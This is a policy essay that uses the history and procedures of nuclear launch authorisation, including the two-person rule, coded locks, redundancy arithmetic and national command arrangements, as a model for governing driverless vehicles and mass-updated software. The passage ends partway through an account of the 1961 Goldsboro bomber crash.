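# Nuclear launch authorisation and redundancy as a model for governing driverless vehicles and other widely deployed software

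## What are nuclear launch controls meant to prevent?

Nuclear launch controls are the procedures, codes, devices and warning checks a nuclear-armed state uses to try to ensure that its weapons explode only on a proper order based on true information. They include the two-person rule, which stops either of two officers from acting alone, locks that open only with the right code, and switches that stay safe in a fire or crash. Most of what outsiders know about them concerns the United States, which has released more doctrine, testimony and declassified documents than any other nuclear power, as the historian Alex Wellerstein (2019) notes in *NC3 Decision Making*. France describes its system of government control in its defence code, while Britain has no single public document on the subject, according to Berghofer (2025) in *Guarding the unthinkable*.

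Driverless cars, and software that a company can change on millions of devices overnight, raise the related problem of how to stop a machine from doing serious harm that nobody with the right to decide wanted. Whether nuclear launch controls are a good model for them depends first on what those controls are meant to prevent.

### Three ways to go wrong

Specialists distinguish three kinds of failure. An accidental launch comes from a malfunction. An unauthorised launch is a deliberate act by someone with no authority to order it. In a mistaken launch, the proper authority gives the order and everyone follows procedure, but the order is based on false information. Former ministers, ambassadors and generals from more than a dozen countries used the same division in the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), which urges every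 nuclear-armed state to strengthen its safeguards without waiting for a treaty.

An accident at Damascus, Arkansas, on 19 September 1980 illustrates the first. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how an Air Force repairman dropped a heavy wrench socket in a Titan II missile silo. The socket rolled off the work platform, fell about seventy feet, bounced and struck the missile, and a pressurised fuel tank began to leak. Eight and a half hours later the vapour exploded, killing one person, and the warhead landed on a roadside without detonating. Nobody had tried to launch anything. Elise Rowan, in her chapter of Ahn, Davydov and colleagues (2015), *Nuclear Scholars Initiative*, lists the accidental detonation of a warhead separately from an accidental launch, but both stem from a malfunction.

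Rowan found no known close call involving unauthorised launch, so the evidence has to come from what people said they would do. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, long the head of the American bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack he would destroy them before they left the ground. Feaver and Geers write in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that President Eisenhower had that same year authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies when there was no time to reach him, and that LeMay believed he had such authority. Whether a strike is authorised therefore depends on how much authority the president has delegated beforehand, and on whether the president and the commander understand the terms the same way.

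The third failure nearly happened in 1979, when American warning staff mistook a training tape for a massive Soviet attack. If a president had believed the warning and ordered retaliation, every officer down the chain could have done the job perfectly. Checking whether the order was genuine would not have prevented the launch, because the president would really have given it.

Some dangers fall outside all three. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2019), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), has separate headings for doctrinal use, in which a state uses the weapon as its plans foresee, and escalatory use, in which a state is drawn into using it as a war worsens. Most launch controls also would not stop a leader who knows the facts and orders a reckless strike, because they are designed to carry out valid orders and block the rest.

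### Always and never

Leaders of states that rely on deterrence demand that nuclear weapons never work without a proper order and always work with one, even after a surprise attack. Dismantling the weapons would meet the first demand but not the second. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never problem, and Feaver and Geers stress that measures serving one demand often endanger the other. They add a third demand, far tighter civilian control than for ordinary weapons, which conflicts with both.

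Emergency authority of the kind Eisenhower granted shows the conflict. It lets forces retaliate after an attack has killed the president or cut communications with Washington. But it works only if the commander has everything needed to issue an order that subordinates will accept. The same commander could then make an unauthorised order look authorised, and the only remaining safeguard is the commander's integrity.

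The same conflict appears in the hardware. An extra safety switch can fail and turn the weapon into a dud. When engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, pressed for additional sensing switches on missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected for this reason. Weaver reports that some safety improvements later took decades to win approval and funding.

The political scientist Scott Sagan set out the demands on the military in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), in a passage reproduced in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. The military had to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, whether striking first or after a catastrophic attack, while avoiding every serious accident and every unauthorised use. Sagan concluded that political leaders had asked the commands "to do the impossible".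 He thought the commands did worse than the public knew, but better than anyone should have expected.

Sometimes one measure serves both purposes. A 1958 Air Force memorandum that Berghofer quotes describes a "Fail Safe" concept under which bombers could take off on a warning but would turn back unless they received a specific further order to fly on to their targets. This protected the bombers from a surprise attack and did no harm if the warning was false. But bombers carrying live weapons sometimes crash. In 1968 the United States ended its separate practice of keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock, the day after one carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland.

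Countries balance these two aims differently. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* describes states that cannot risk their nuclear force failing in the worst case, and that may therefore loosen their controls as a crisis deepens. For a state with a small arsenal and a strong neighbour, making sure its weapons always work when ordered can seem more urgent than preventing accidental or unauthorised use.

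### Rare events and the limits of experience

Nuclear specialists call an unintended nuclear explosion a low-probability, high-consequence event. Both features make it hard to regulate. The risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick divided risk into three questions, which Rowan adopts: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Multiplying the probability of each possible event by its harm and adding the products gives the expected loss, which is the average harm per year over a very long run.

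One imaginary technology causes 100 fatal accidents a year, each killing one person. Another usually causes none, but each year it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a single event that kills a million people.

- First technology: 100 × 1 = 100 expected deaths a year.
- Second technology: 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths a year.

The two technologies need different rules even though their averages match. A regulator of the first can track its danger by counting accidents. If the accidents are independent, the yearly total will usually fall within ten or twenty of 100, so a doubling of the danger shows up within a year, and investigators learn something from each accident. The regulator of the second has no accidents to count. If the estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year is right, the chance of fifty years without a disaster is 99.5%. If the true risk is a hundred times higher, at 1 in 100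 a year, that chance is still about 60%, so fifty years without a disaster would do little to show which figure is right.

Someone who cares only about averages could fairly treat two risks of 100 expected deaths a year as equal if the probabilities were known. Suppose instead that an analyst is 90% confident that the annual probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but gives a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The expected loss is then about 1,090 deaths a year, about eleven times the first estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the estimate is wrong. Uncertainty about the probability of a rare catastrophe can therefore matter more than the estimate itself.

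No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident or without authority. Rowan cites a former Air Force chief of staff who put the chance of an unauthorised missile launch "as close to zero as anything I can imagine", and two former defence secretaries, Robert McNamara and William Perry, who attributed the absence of nuclear war since 1945 partly to luck. The record is consistent with either view. Weaver summarises an early American study that gave a one-in-five chance per decade that a hydrogen bomb loaded on an aircraft would go off. Even at that rate, four decades out of five would pass without a detonation.

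A nuclear launch is also irreversible because, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Use Authority*, nobody can recall or abort a nuclear-armed missile once it has left. A firm that ships a faulty product can withdraw it, pay compensation and do better next time. After a nuclear launch there may be no later chance to do better, so the checks have to come first.

Officials saw early on that the larger harm called for the stricter limit. Another Pentagon study of the period proposed tolerating a 1 in 125 chance per year of an accidental atomic bomb explosion, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance for a hydrogen bomb, a limit 800 times as strict. Judged by blast alone, that is stricter than needed to equalise the expected losses. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful flattens about a hundred times the area.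 The proposal rested on a guess that the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major earthquakes, and 1 in 125 a year now looks very lax.

### Two kinds of redundancy

Redundancy means having more than one component or person for a task, and it comes in two forms with opposite effects.

In one form of redundancy, any single part is enough to do the job. A Boeing 747 has four engines and can fly relatively safely on one. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the theory to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was working out how to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. If one part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, two independent parts have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing. This form of redundancy makes it more certain that something will happen, so it serves the "always" requirement.

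In the other form of redundancy, all the parts must agree before anything happens, as when two officers must both turn a key to launch. Requiring more parts to agree makes a wrongful launch less likely, but it also makes a rightful launch more likely to fail.

The size of the trade is easy to work out. Let *p* be the chance that one keyholder turns the key when it ought to stay still, and *q* the chance that one keyholder fails to turn it when a proper order has come. With *n* independent keys, all of them necessary:

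- chance of wrongful action = pⁿ
- chance that a rightful action fails = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If any one key is enough, the formulas change places: wrongful action has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and a rightful action fails with probability qⁿ. Setting both *p* and *q* at 0.01 gives these results:

| Arrangement | Wrongful action | Rightful action fails |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 1% | 1% |
| Two keys, both needed | 0.01% | 1.99% |
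| Three keys, all needed | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| Two keys, either enough | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three keys, any two enough | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Adding a second key lowers the chance of wrongful action by 0.99 percentage points and raises the chance of failure by the same amount. Adding a third lowers the chance of wrongful action by less than a hundredth of a point and raises the chance of failure by almost a full point, 99 times as much.

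Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is and how often the occasion for it arises. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) worked this out in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* for firms that accept or reject projects. A second approval is worth requiring when the projects that two reviewers disagree on are bad on average. That is more likely when bad proposals outnumber good ones, or when a bad one costs far more than a good one earns. A nuclear launch is an extreme case, since nearly every occasion on which somebody might launch is a wrong one. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) give a general condition for when unanimity is the best rule in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. With the numbers above, all three keys should be required only if wrongful actions, weighted by how often the occasion for them arises, do at least 99 times the harm of missed rightful ones.

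People who design for safety tend to guard only against a system acting when it shouldn't, and overlook the risk that it will fail to act when it should. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, the political scientist Larry Heimann (1993) drew on NASA's experience with the space shuttle to argue for a theory of reliability that covers both kinds of error. In the nuclear case, a system that might fail to launch when ordered is a strategic weakness even if no order ever comes. Wellerstein reports the main objections to requiring more people at the top to agree to a launch. Leaders under attack may have to decide very fast, and an enemy may hope to paralyse the system by killing one of the people whose consent it needs.

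As the last row of the table shows, requiring any two of three keys partly solves this problem, cutting both errors to about a thirtieth of the single-key figure. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that enough fallible reviewers, in the right arrangement, can come as close to perfect judgement as you like, limited only by the cost of the reviewers.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent. It fails when one cause defeats several safeguards together, which is known as common-cause failure. In 1982, for example, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. Two launch officers who receive the same valid order, based on the same false alarm, are in a similar position, so their two keys give strong protection against an unauthorised launch but very little against a mistaken one.

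That is one reason why designers use defence in depth instead of simply adding more keys. Defence in depth means having layers of different kinds, so that one failure does not lead to disaster. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) take their definition from the American nuclear power regulator, which holds that "no single layer, no matter how robust" should carry the whole burden. They find the same idea under other names in aviation, chemical plants, biosecurity and the design of nuclear warheads. In these fields, failures are serious, systems are complicated and what might go wrong is poorly understood. For nuclear weapons the layers include guards, codes, a second officer, the switches inside the warhead and a second source of warning. Codes guard against a thief and a second source of warning guards against a faulty radar,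 so neither can replace the other.

When harm requires every safeguard to fail, the probabilities multiply, as they do when a launch requires every key to turn, and rightful actions are blocked in the same way. Nuclear forces can tolerate this because their weapons are relatively few, hardly ever needed, and normally off, which usually keeps them safe. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, puts the Soviet arsenal at its peak at tens of thousands of warheads, with thousands on alert, but that is still few compared with most manufactured things. If the two-key rule from the table were applied to a system that takes a million rightful actions a day, it would block about 19,900 of them. Which nuclear safeguards work only because the weapons are few, rarely used and normally off, and which would still work on machines that are numerous, often used and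 normally on?

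## How is a nuclear launch ordered, and at which steps must two people agree?

In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. The two-person rule applies only below the president. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a comparison of all nine nuclear-armed states, describes this as a split between authority and ability. The president can order a launch but cannot fire a missile, and the crews who fire the missiles have no authority to decide. Dividing the ability to fire among several people makes it likely that missiles are launched only when the right person gives the order.

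The president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch began as a safeguard against generals. In August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the military planned to drop a third atomic bomb, and President Truman told commanders not to use another without his explicit approval. The National Security Council put this principle in writing in 1948. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces this history. *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* (Dumbacher) also describes sole authority as one of the measures meant to guard against rogue commanders and mistakes by crews.

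Presidents have sometimes delegated the authority to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower gave commanders that authority for emergencies. Standing orders codenamed Furtherance also provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson had these orders revised in 1968, as every adviser at the meeting recommended. The last known delegation, to the commander of North American air defence, ended in 1992.

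### From the president to the command centre

Feaver told a Senate committee in 2017 that there are two kinds of case, one in which the military wakes up the president and one in which the president wakes up the military. The procedure developed around the first. The fullest recent account is Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2025), which draws on interviews with former officials.

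Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost at once. Officers judge whether the warning is real at the air defence headquarters in Colorado, at Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces, and at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Ground radars, which work on a different physical principle, can add evidence about ten minutes after launch. The officers add increasingly senior people to a conference call, and in a large surprise attack they would add the president immediately. This is the only stage at which anyone formally checks the facts, and it has produced false warnings.

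On the call, the head of Strategic Command would probably explain the options. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer, could give advice. None of the three has a veto. Experts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. If the president wants to discuss a strike, the duty officer in charge of the Pentagon centre opens a more formal "decision conference".

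A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a briefcase of about 40 pounds containing a book of prepared strike options that lawyers have already reviewed against the law of armed conflict. The president can also request a different strike, and planners can prepare a small one fairly quickly, with a shortened legal review. Knight-Boyle describes secure communications equipment inside the briefcase, but Lewis and Tertrais write that the football is not a communication device and that the president's secure telephone is separate.

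The president then has to prove their identity. An officer at the command centre reads out a challenge, and the president answers from a code card called the "biscuit", reportedly with two letters of the military alphabet. This authentication code proves that the order comes from someone entitled to give it. It does not unlock any weapons, and a correct answer is not evidence that the order is sensible.

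Some presidents have lost track of the card. Jimmy Carter's reportedly went to the dry cleaner in a suit, Bill Clinton apparently mislaid his for months, and Ronald Reagan's ended up in a hospital bag with his clothes after he was shot in 1981. Such lapses threaten the "always" requirement more than the "never" one. A thief with the card would still have to contact the command centre and impersonate the president, whereas a president without it might be unable to give a valid order in time.

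### Who could refuse the president?

Some official descriptions give the defence secretary the job of confirming that the order came from the president. William Perry, defence secretary in the 1990s, says the order can go straight to the commanders and the secretary has no authority to stop it. By statute, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs has no command authority (National Institute for Public Policy, 2025). General Mark Milley, then chairman, told the Speaker of the House in January 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command.

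That leaves the officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command, who know whether an attack is under way and are obliged by military law to refuse an illegal order. General Robert Kehler, who once ran Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if an order came out of the blue, he would ask whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake. If no missiles were in the air, there would be time to ask, and to bring other advisers onto the line.

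According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), by contrast, nobody in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully prevent a launch once the president has ordered it. The two accounts conflict over illegal orders, but much less over orders that are lawful and reckless, because the duty to refuse doesn't cover bad judgement. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, thinks there is little protection against a president who behaves erratically during a war, when it is far easier to argue that a strike is legal. It is also unclear how a dispute over an order's legality would end. At the 2017 hearing, a senator asked Kehler what would happen if a president ignored a military lawyer's objection, and he replied that it would be a "very interesting constitutional situation".

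Officials have twice tried to add an informal check. In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the military to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on an emergency order from the president. In January 2021, Milley asked officers in the nuclear command system to call him if such an order arrived. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had the legal power to delay an order, so the checks would have worked only if subordinates had cooperated.

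### What the crews check

After accepting the order, the command centre converts it into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock missiles and warheads. The centre can send it within about a minute of the president's decision. If an attack has destroyed the Pentagon, an airborne command post can take over.

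Minuteman missiles, the American land-based force, are kept in underground silos. Two officers in an underground launch control centre receive the message and open a safe with two locks, one for each officer. The safe holds sealed authenticators, which are cards printed in advance with codes that the officers compare with those in the message. If the codes match, the officers know that the message is genuine, but not why the president gave the order or whether anyone has attacked the United States.

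The officers then enter the strike plan number and the unlocking codes, without which their keys would not work. At the set time, they turn their launch keys together. The key switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

Two turned keys count as one vote. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews, and it takes two votes to launch. This is a case of threshold authorisation, a rule that any *m* of *n* named people or keys must approve an act. Here it means two crews of five, with both officers needed in each. With the earlier table's 1% error rates for each officer, a crew votes wrongly with probability 0.0001 and fails to vote when it should with probability 0.0199. For the squadron as a whole:

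- chance of a wrongful launch ≈ 10 × 0.0001² = 1 in 10 million
- chance that a proper launch fails ≈ 5 × 0.0199⁴ ≈ 8 in 10 million

Votes from any two of the five crews are enough to launch, so ten different pairs could cause an improper launch. A proper launch fails only if at least four crews fail to vote. The vote among crews makes both errors very rare, which a single pair of keys could not do.

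The calculation assumes that the officers err independently. This is reasonable for a breakdown or a moment of madness, but not for an order based on a false warning, because all five crews read the same message.

The voting system also shows how the "always" requirement conflicts with the "never" requirement. An attack might leave only one crew alive, and Lewis and Tertrais note that a single crew can in some circumstances launch up to 50 missiles. By the usual account, a lone vote starts a timer, and any other crew can cancel it with an "inhibit" command before the time runs out. That protects against one rogue crew, but it gives dissenters no veto over a genuine order. Knight-Boyle points out that the missiles would still launch if three of the five crews refused. They could launch two minutes after the order arrived.

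On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer, who is second in command, authenticate the message. They open a double safe, for which each knows only one combination, and take out the key needed to fire. Four people take part in the launch: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. The missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order. Until 1997 a submarine crew could physically launch without a code from outside, so the main barrier was the number of people who had to cooperate. Some reports suggest that captains are expected to contact headquarters if an order seems out of place, and at least one captain has said he would insist on confirmation and a reason. That would be a check on whether the order is wise, but it depends on the captain.

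Bomber crews also need two people to authenticate an order, but they have more time. Bombers are not normally on alert, and they take hours to reach their targets. They can turn back until they release their weapons, so they are the only one of the three forces that gives the president time to reconsider.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, asked during his training for a Minuteman crew how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know. It pulled him out of training, and a board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. Hering said he was willing to launch and only wanted to know what check existed. He lost his appeal and left the service.

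The Air Force's position had some merit. Feaver told the Senate that people down the chain of command presume an order is legal if it reaches them properly, and a deterrent would be weak if it depended on each lieutenant's opinion of the president. An underground crew is also badly placed to judge an order, since it knows nothing about the crisis. Disobeying a lawful order in wartime can be punished by death, so an officer who doubts an order is under heavy pressure to comply.

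All of this is a reason to give the check to other people, who have the facts and the time to weigh them. Hering's question was good because there was no such formal check higher up either.

### Who must agree in other countries

Other nuclear-armed states have different procedures, which the table shows as Lewis and Tertrais reported them in 2019. Much of this information comes from interviews and from books by former officials.

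| State | Who decides | Who else takes part at the top | Codes and custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff prepare the permission together with the president | General Staff holds the launch codes |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Two officials, one civilian and one military, authenticate the order | No coded locks on the warheads; several crew members must act together |
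| France | President | Head of the president's military staff reportedly enters a code of his own | A separate security chain, mostly gendarmes, verifies the order |
| India | Prime minister, within a Political Council | National security adviser probably authenticates the order | Civilian agencies long kept the warheads; a 2017 doctrine gives them to the military |
| Pakistan | Committee of ministers and commanders, chaired by the prime minister | The committee seeks consensus but can decide by majority | Three people each hold part of the enabling code; strategic forces do not control warheads in peacetime |

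Pakistan is the clearest case of a committee making the launch decision, although Lewis and Tertrais suspect that the military would decide in practice. In November 2025 a constitutional amendment abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs, one of the military members of the committee.

In Russia it isn't clear whether the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff merely confirm the president's order or could block it. Bruce Blair, a scholar and former American launch officer, wrote that in Soviet times the president and the minister had the right to use nuclear weapons, while the General Staff and the force commanders had the ability. Russia also has a system called Perimetr, through which officers could pass on a launch order if nuclear explosions had hit Russian territory and all contact with the leadership was lost. Someone has to switch it on beforehand, and the launch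 process still involves a person.

Britain relies on its submarine crews to prevent an unauthorised launch, where other countries rely on codes. The Ministry of Defence has said that coded locks are not relevant to its submarines because so many crew members must act together. One historian believed that the chief of the defence staff had to add his own codes to the prime minister's, but former officials strongly deny it. Each prime minister also writes a letter to every submarine commander, to be opened if the government has been destroyed. The options put to past prime ministers included retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander and placing the submarine under allied command.

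When a separate agency holds the warheads, a launch can require its cooperation even if no law requires two people to agree. While Indian civilian agencies held the warheads, a prime minister who wanted a strike needed them to hand the warheads over, and they could at least have asked why. China has also kept warheads apart from missiles. This arrangement slows a launch, which matters less to a state that expects to strike only in retaliation. It cannot work on submarine patrols, where the warheads must already be on the missiles, and both countries have been building missile submarines.

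### A second voice at the top

Several American proposals would give someone besides the president a say in a launch order. They differ over who that should be and whether that person could veto it.

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill in January 2025 that would require Congress to approve any nuclear first strike. Representative Scott Peters proposed in May 2025 that the defence secretary certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested in 2017 that the defence secretary certify that the order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except when the country is under attack. *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* (Singh, 2018) argues for this kind of concurrence within the executive branch, which would leave the president in command and spare officers from having to judge the law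 themselves. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) recommends only that, where time allows, the president be required to hear from the vice president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, none of whom could veto the decision.

One objection to requiring a second person's consent is that it takes too long. Moniz and Nunn (2019), a former energy secretary and a former senator, explain in *The President and Nuclear Weapons* that the whole system was designed for speed because of fear of a surprise Soviet attack. The objection is strong in such an attack but weak when the president is considering a first strike, and the Union of Concerned Scientists holds that the vast majority of scenarios leave time for several people to decide.

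Some also worry that a more complicated procedure weakens deterrence. A CSIS brief on such proposals records the concern that added complexity and uncertainty would damage American credibility with enemies and allies. Lewis and Tertrais looked for evidence that adversaries take collective systems less seriously and found little.

The constitutional objection is harder to dismiss. The Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, gave Congress the power to direct military operations, and the drafters of the 1787 Constitution left that wording out. Singh reads the omission as a strong sign that directing operations belongs to the president. Others reply that Congress makes the rules for the armed forces, and that the president commands freely only where Congress has not legislated. Singh's main objection to requiring Congress's approval is practical, since one chamber might authorise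 a strike while the other refused, and a president could not credibly threaten an enemy without first winning a public vote. Singh concedes that requiring a second official in the executive branch to agree also raises a constitutional problem, because only the president is commander in chief.

Knight-Boyle rejects two-person control at the top because it would give an unelected official a veto over an elected president. A cabinet member would be a weak check, since the president would have chosen them. Officials would also have to settle whether the country was "under attack", possibly during a crisis. Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons, and treats this as a reason to get rid of them.

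The point about appointees is weaker than it seems. Schlesinger served in Nixon's cabinet, yet he was the one who tried to check Nixon's control of nuclear weapons. A legal power to refuse would have strengthened his position. A second key also would not have stopped presidents from restraining their advisers, because it can only block a launch. Kos and Gibbons recount that in 1962 the Joint Chiefs unanimously recommended bombing the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, but Kennedy chose a blockade. They also report that Nixon later said he had considered using nuclear weapons four times.

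Sah and Stiglitz's test is whether the orders on which two reviewers disagree are bad on average. For a first strike with no attack under way, that seems very likely. Wrongly approving one could start a nuclear war, while wrongly refusing one would usually delay the decision by hours, and the president could argue the case again in that time. For retaliation under fire, it is much less clear that the disputed orders are bad on average. The exemption for responding to an attack therefore makes sense, but it would let through a launch based on a false warning.

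William Perry and the policy analyst Tom Collina would deal with that danger by ending the option to launch on warning and taking land-based missiles off alert. Greg Weaver objects that the Minuteman guidance system was built to run continuously and often fails when crews switch it back on. He adds that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. These objections apply mainly to taking missiles off alert. A president could keep them on alert and still decide in advance never to launch on a warning alone.

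### Commitments to human control

Governments have recently promised that a person rather than a machine will decide whether to launch, but not that a second person must agree. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later the American defence act for fiscal 2025 became law. Section 1638 makes it national policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that validate orders and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision.

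The Lima statement covers the decision, while section 1638 mainly covers what happens afterwards, where the two-person rule already applies. Neither includes a commitment that people will judge the warning on which the president acts. The Biden administration went further in its 2022 nuclear posture review, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president as well as to carrying out the order. One person in the loop would satisfy all three, so none conflicts with the president's sole authority to order a launch.

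The principle still lacked working detail two years after Lima. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) calls for cooperative security agreements to turn the principle into operational safeguards. The Lima statement has no provision for either government to check what the other has automated.

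## How do codes and built-in devices stop a weapon from detonating by accident or without permission?

Protection against accidental or unauthorised detonation has to be inside the weapon. Launch procedures and promises of human control guard against a bad order, but they do nothing to keep a bomb in a burning aircraft from detonating, and little to stop a thief or rogue officer who already has the weapon.

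At first, crews prevented accidental nuclear explosions by keeping the nuclear core out of the bomb. The core travelled in its own container, and someone usually inserted it in the bomb bay during the flight. In *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, Sandia engineers Plummer and Greenwood (1998) rate this as the best protection there has been, because no nuclear weapon existed until someone put the pieces together. Weaver counts more than thirty accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960. Some set off the conventional explosive, but none risked a nuclear explosion.

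From the late 1950s the laboratories sealed the core into the weapon at the factory, for reasons given in Wolfgang's *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (2012). Separate cores exposed workers to radiation and were hard to track. Inserting one in mid-air was risky, and inserting one into a missile's warhead in flight was impossible. Sealed weapons were also ready immediately if the Soviet Union attacked without warning. But every weapon was now a complete bomb, and only switches kept electricity from its detonators.

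### Locks against people

In 1958 an Air Force safety group reviewed the warhead for the first American long-range missiles. Stevens (2001), the Sandia engineer who briefed the group, recalls in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that it concluded anyone who understood the circuits could detonate the warhead with a little equipment and time, so the main safeguard was the guards. Stevens's supervisor, Bob Peurifoy, found this unacceptable and added switches that close only when they sense the missile accelerating at launch, which a technician in a depot cannot easily imitate.

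Switches of this kind, called environmental sensing devices, are no use in a nuclear demolition charge. Soldiers carry the charge to its target and set it off with a timer, so the switch would have no distinctive conditions to detect on the way. For weapons like this, Donald Wilkes, also at Sandia, invented a switch that closes only after it receives a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. This switch became the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code.

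The demand for such a lock came from Europe, where American weapons were loaded on allied aircraft with allied pilots. The textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* quotes Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, describing a loaded aircraft on a German runway with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist from the Los Alamos laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead. Agnew toured with a congressional committee in December 1960 and came home convinced that Sandia's coded switch could solve the problem.

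Kennedy ordered PALs for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, about 7,000, and Congress provided $23 million. The textbook chapter presents this as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, but Stevens dates the order to 6 June 1962, four months before the crisis. Officials justified the policy to Congress as protection against foreigners, but Wiesner's own main worry was an American commander acting alone. Military officers disliked the device enough to insist on changing its name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link.

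Under the published rule, a modern warhead can detonate only with authorisation from the president, an environment that matches real use, and a clear sign of intent from the commander on the spot. The permissive action link (PAL) enforces the first condition. Engineers bury it deep in the weapon so that no one can bypass it simply by opening the case. Headquarters can work out each weapon's code from a master code, but a technician who learns one weapon's code while changing its battery cannot use it to work out the master code.

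Limits on wrong attempts matter because the codes are short. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, and someone who could try one every five seconds would get through them all in about 14 hours. If the lock allows ten tries at a six-digit code, a guesser's chance is 1 in 100,000 however long they have the weapon. After the last try the weapon locks itself and has to go back to the factory, and some later types of lock also disable the weapon. The limit also makes the weapon less certain to work when its use is authorised, since a frightened crew with the right code can mistype it.

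A coded lock prevents unauthorised use only if its code is secret, and whether the Minuteman missile codes were secret has long been disputed. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command feared the codes would not reach its crews in an emergency and therefore set them all to 00000000. By his account, crews had to confirm the zeros as part of the launch checklist until 1977. The Air Force later told the House Armed Services Committee that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, and named Blair as the source of the error. Both statements could be literally true, because no crew has ever enabled a Minuteman for a wartime launch, so the Air Force's statement doesn't settle which digits the locks held. If Blair was right, two crews would still have had to cooperate to launch, but they would not have needed a code from their superiors.

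Sandia kept these locks physically separate from the devices that guard against accidents. Stevens explains that one switch cannot do both jobs well because the two jobs require different timing. A lock against unauthorised use should unlock as soon as a proper order arrives, so that the weapon is ready, whereas a switch that guards against accidents should keep its circuit broken until the last possible moment, ideally until after launch.

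### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up with two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs on board. Three of the eight crew died. One bomb fell into a waterlogged field and broke apart. A piece containing uranium sank so deep that the Air Force gave up after digging fifty feet and bought the right to stop anyone else from digging there. The other bomb came down on its parachute with little damage. Its explosion would have been about 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

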